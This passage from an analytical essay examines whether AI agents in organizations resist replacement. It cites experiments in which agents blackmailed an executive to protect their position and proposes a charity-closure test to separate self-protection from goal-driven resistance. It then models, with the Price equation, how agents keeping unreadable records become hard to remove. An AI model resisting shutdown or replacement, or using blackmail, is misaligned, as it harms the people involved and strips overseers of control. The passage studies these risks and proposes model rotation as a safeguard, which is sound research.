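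An agent that protects itself also doesn't necessarily protect the organization. Blackmailing an executive could ruin the company, and the experiments by Lynch and colleagues threatened the agent's place in the company but never the company's existence. To learn whether AI staff would keep an organization going, researchers could simulate a charity that can hand its money to another charity, varying whether the other charity does the work better and whether the agents keep running after the transfer.

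| If the charity closes | Agents guided by its goal | Agents protecting themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The work improves and the agents stop | Accept | Resist |
| The work improves and the agents keep running | Accept | No reason to resist |
| The work suffers and the agents stop | Resist | Resist |
| The work suffers and the agents keep running | Resist | No reason to resist |

The first row is the most useful because it leaves self-protection as the only reason to resist. Researchers can also run the same AI agents through all four cases with everything else unchanged, which they can't do with people.

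### Selection among AI agents

Even agents that never try to protect themselves could become hard to remove. Harré treats AI agents inside firms as subject to selection of their own, because managers keep and copy some and drop others. He uses the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, with no change in the trait during copying, it is:

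Change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies each agent has in the next period, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when agents with more of the trait get copied more.

Suppose a firm runs ten agents. Five keep their records in a form that any other model can read, and five use a form that only they can use easily. None of them does this to avoid being replaced. At the end of the year the manager replaces some agents, but removing those with the unusual records is expensive. The firm ends up with four agents that keep readable records and six that keep the unusual kind.

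Here *z* is 1 for the unusual records and 0 for the others, and *w* is 1.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The covariance of *w* and *z* is 0.1 and the average *w* is 1, so the share of agents that are hard to remove rises from 50 to 60 per cent in a year.

Harré's version for firms adds separate terms for selection among human staff, among AI agents and between firms, and for the effects of people and AI on one another. These effects can oppose one another. A firm that can't replace its AI agents may lose business to one that switches to better models every few months. An organization without competitors, such as a tax office, doesn't face that pressure.

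Organizations could guard against this by regularly putting a different model in each post, much as some early English trade unions rotated their delegates until the job became too specialized. An AI agent can pass on everything it has written down, so rotation should be more practical for AI staff than for human staff, as long as someone insists that the records stay readable.
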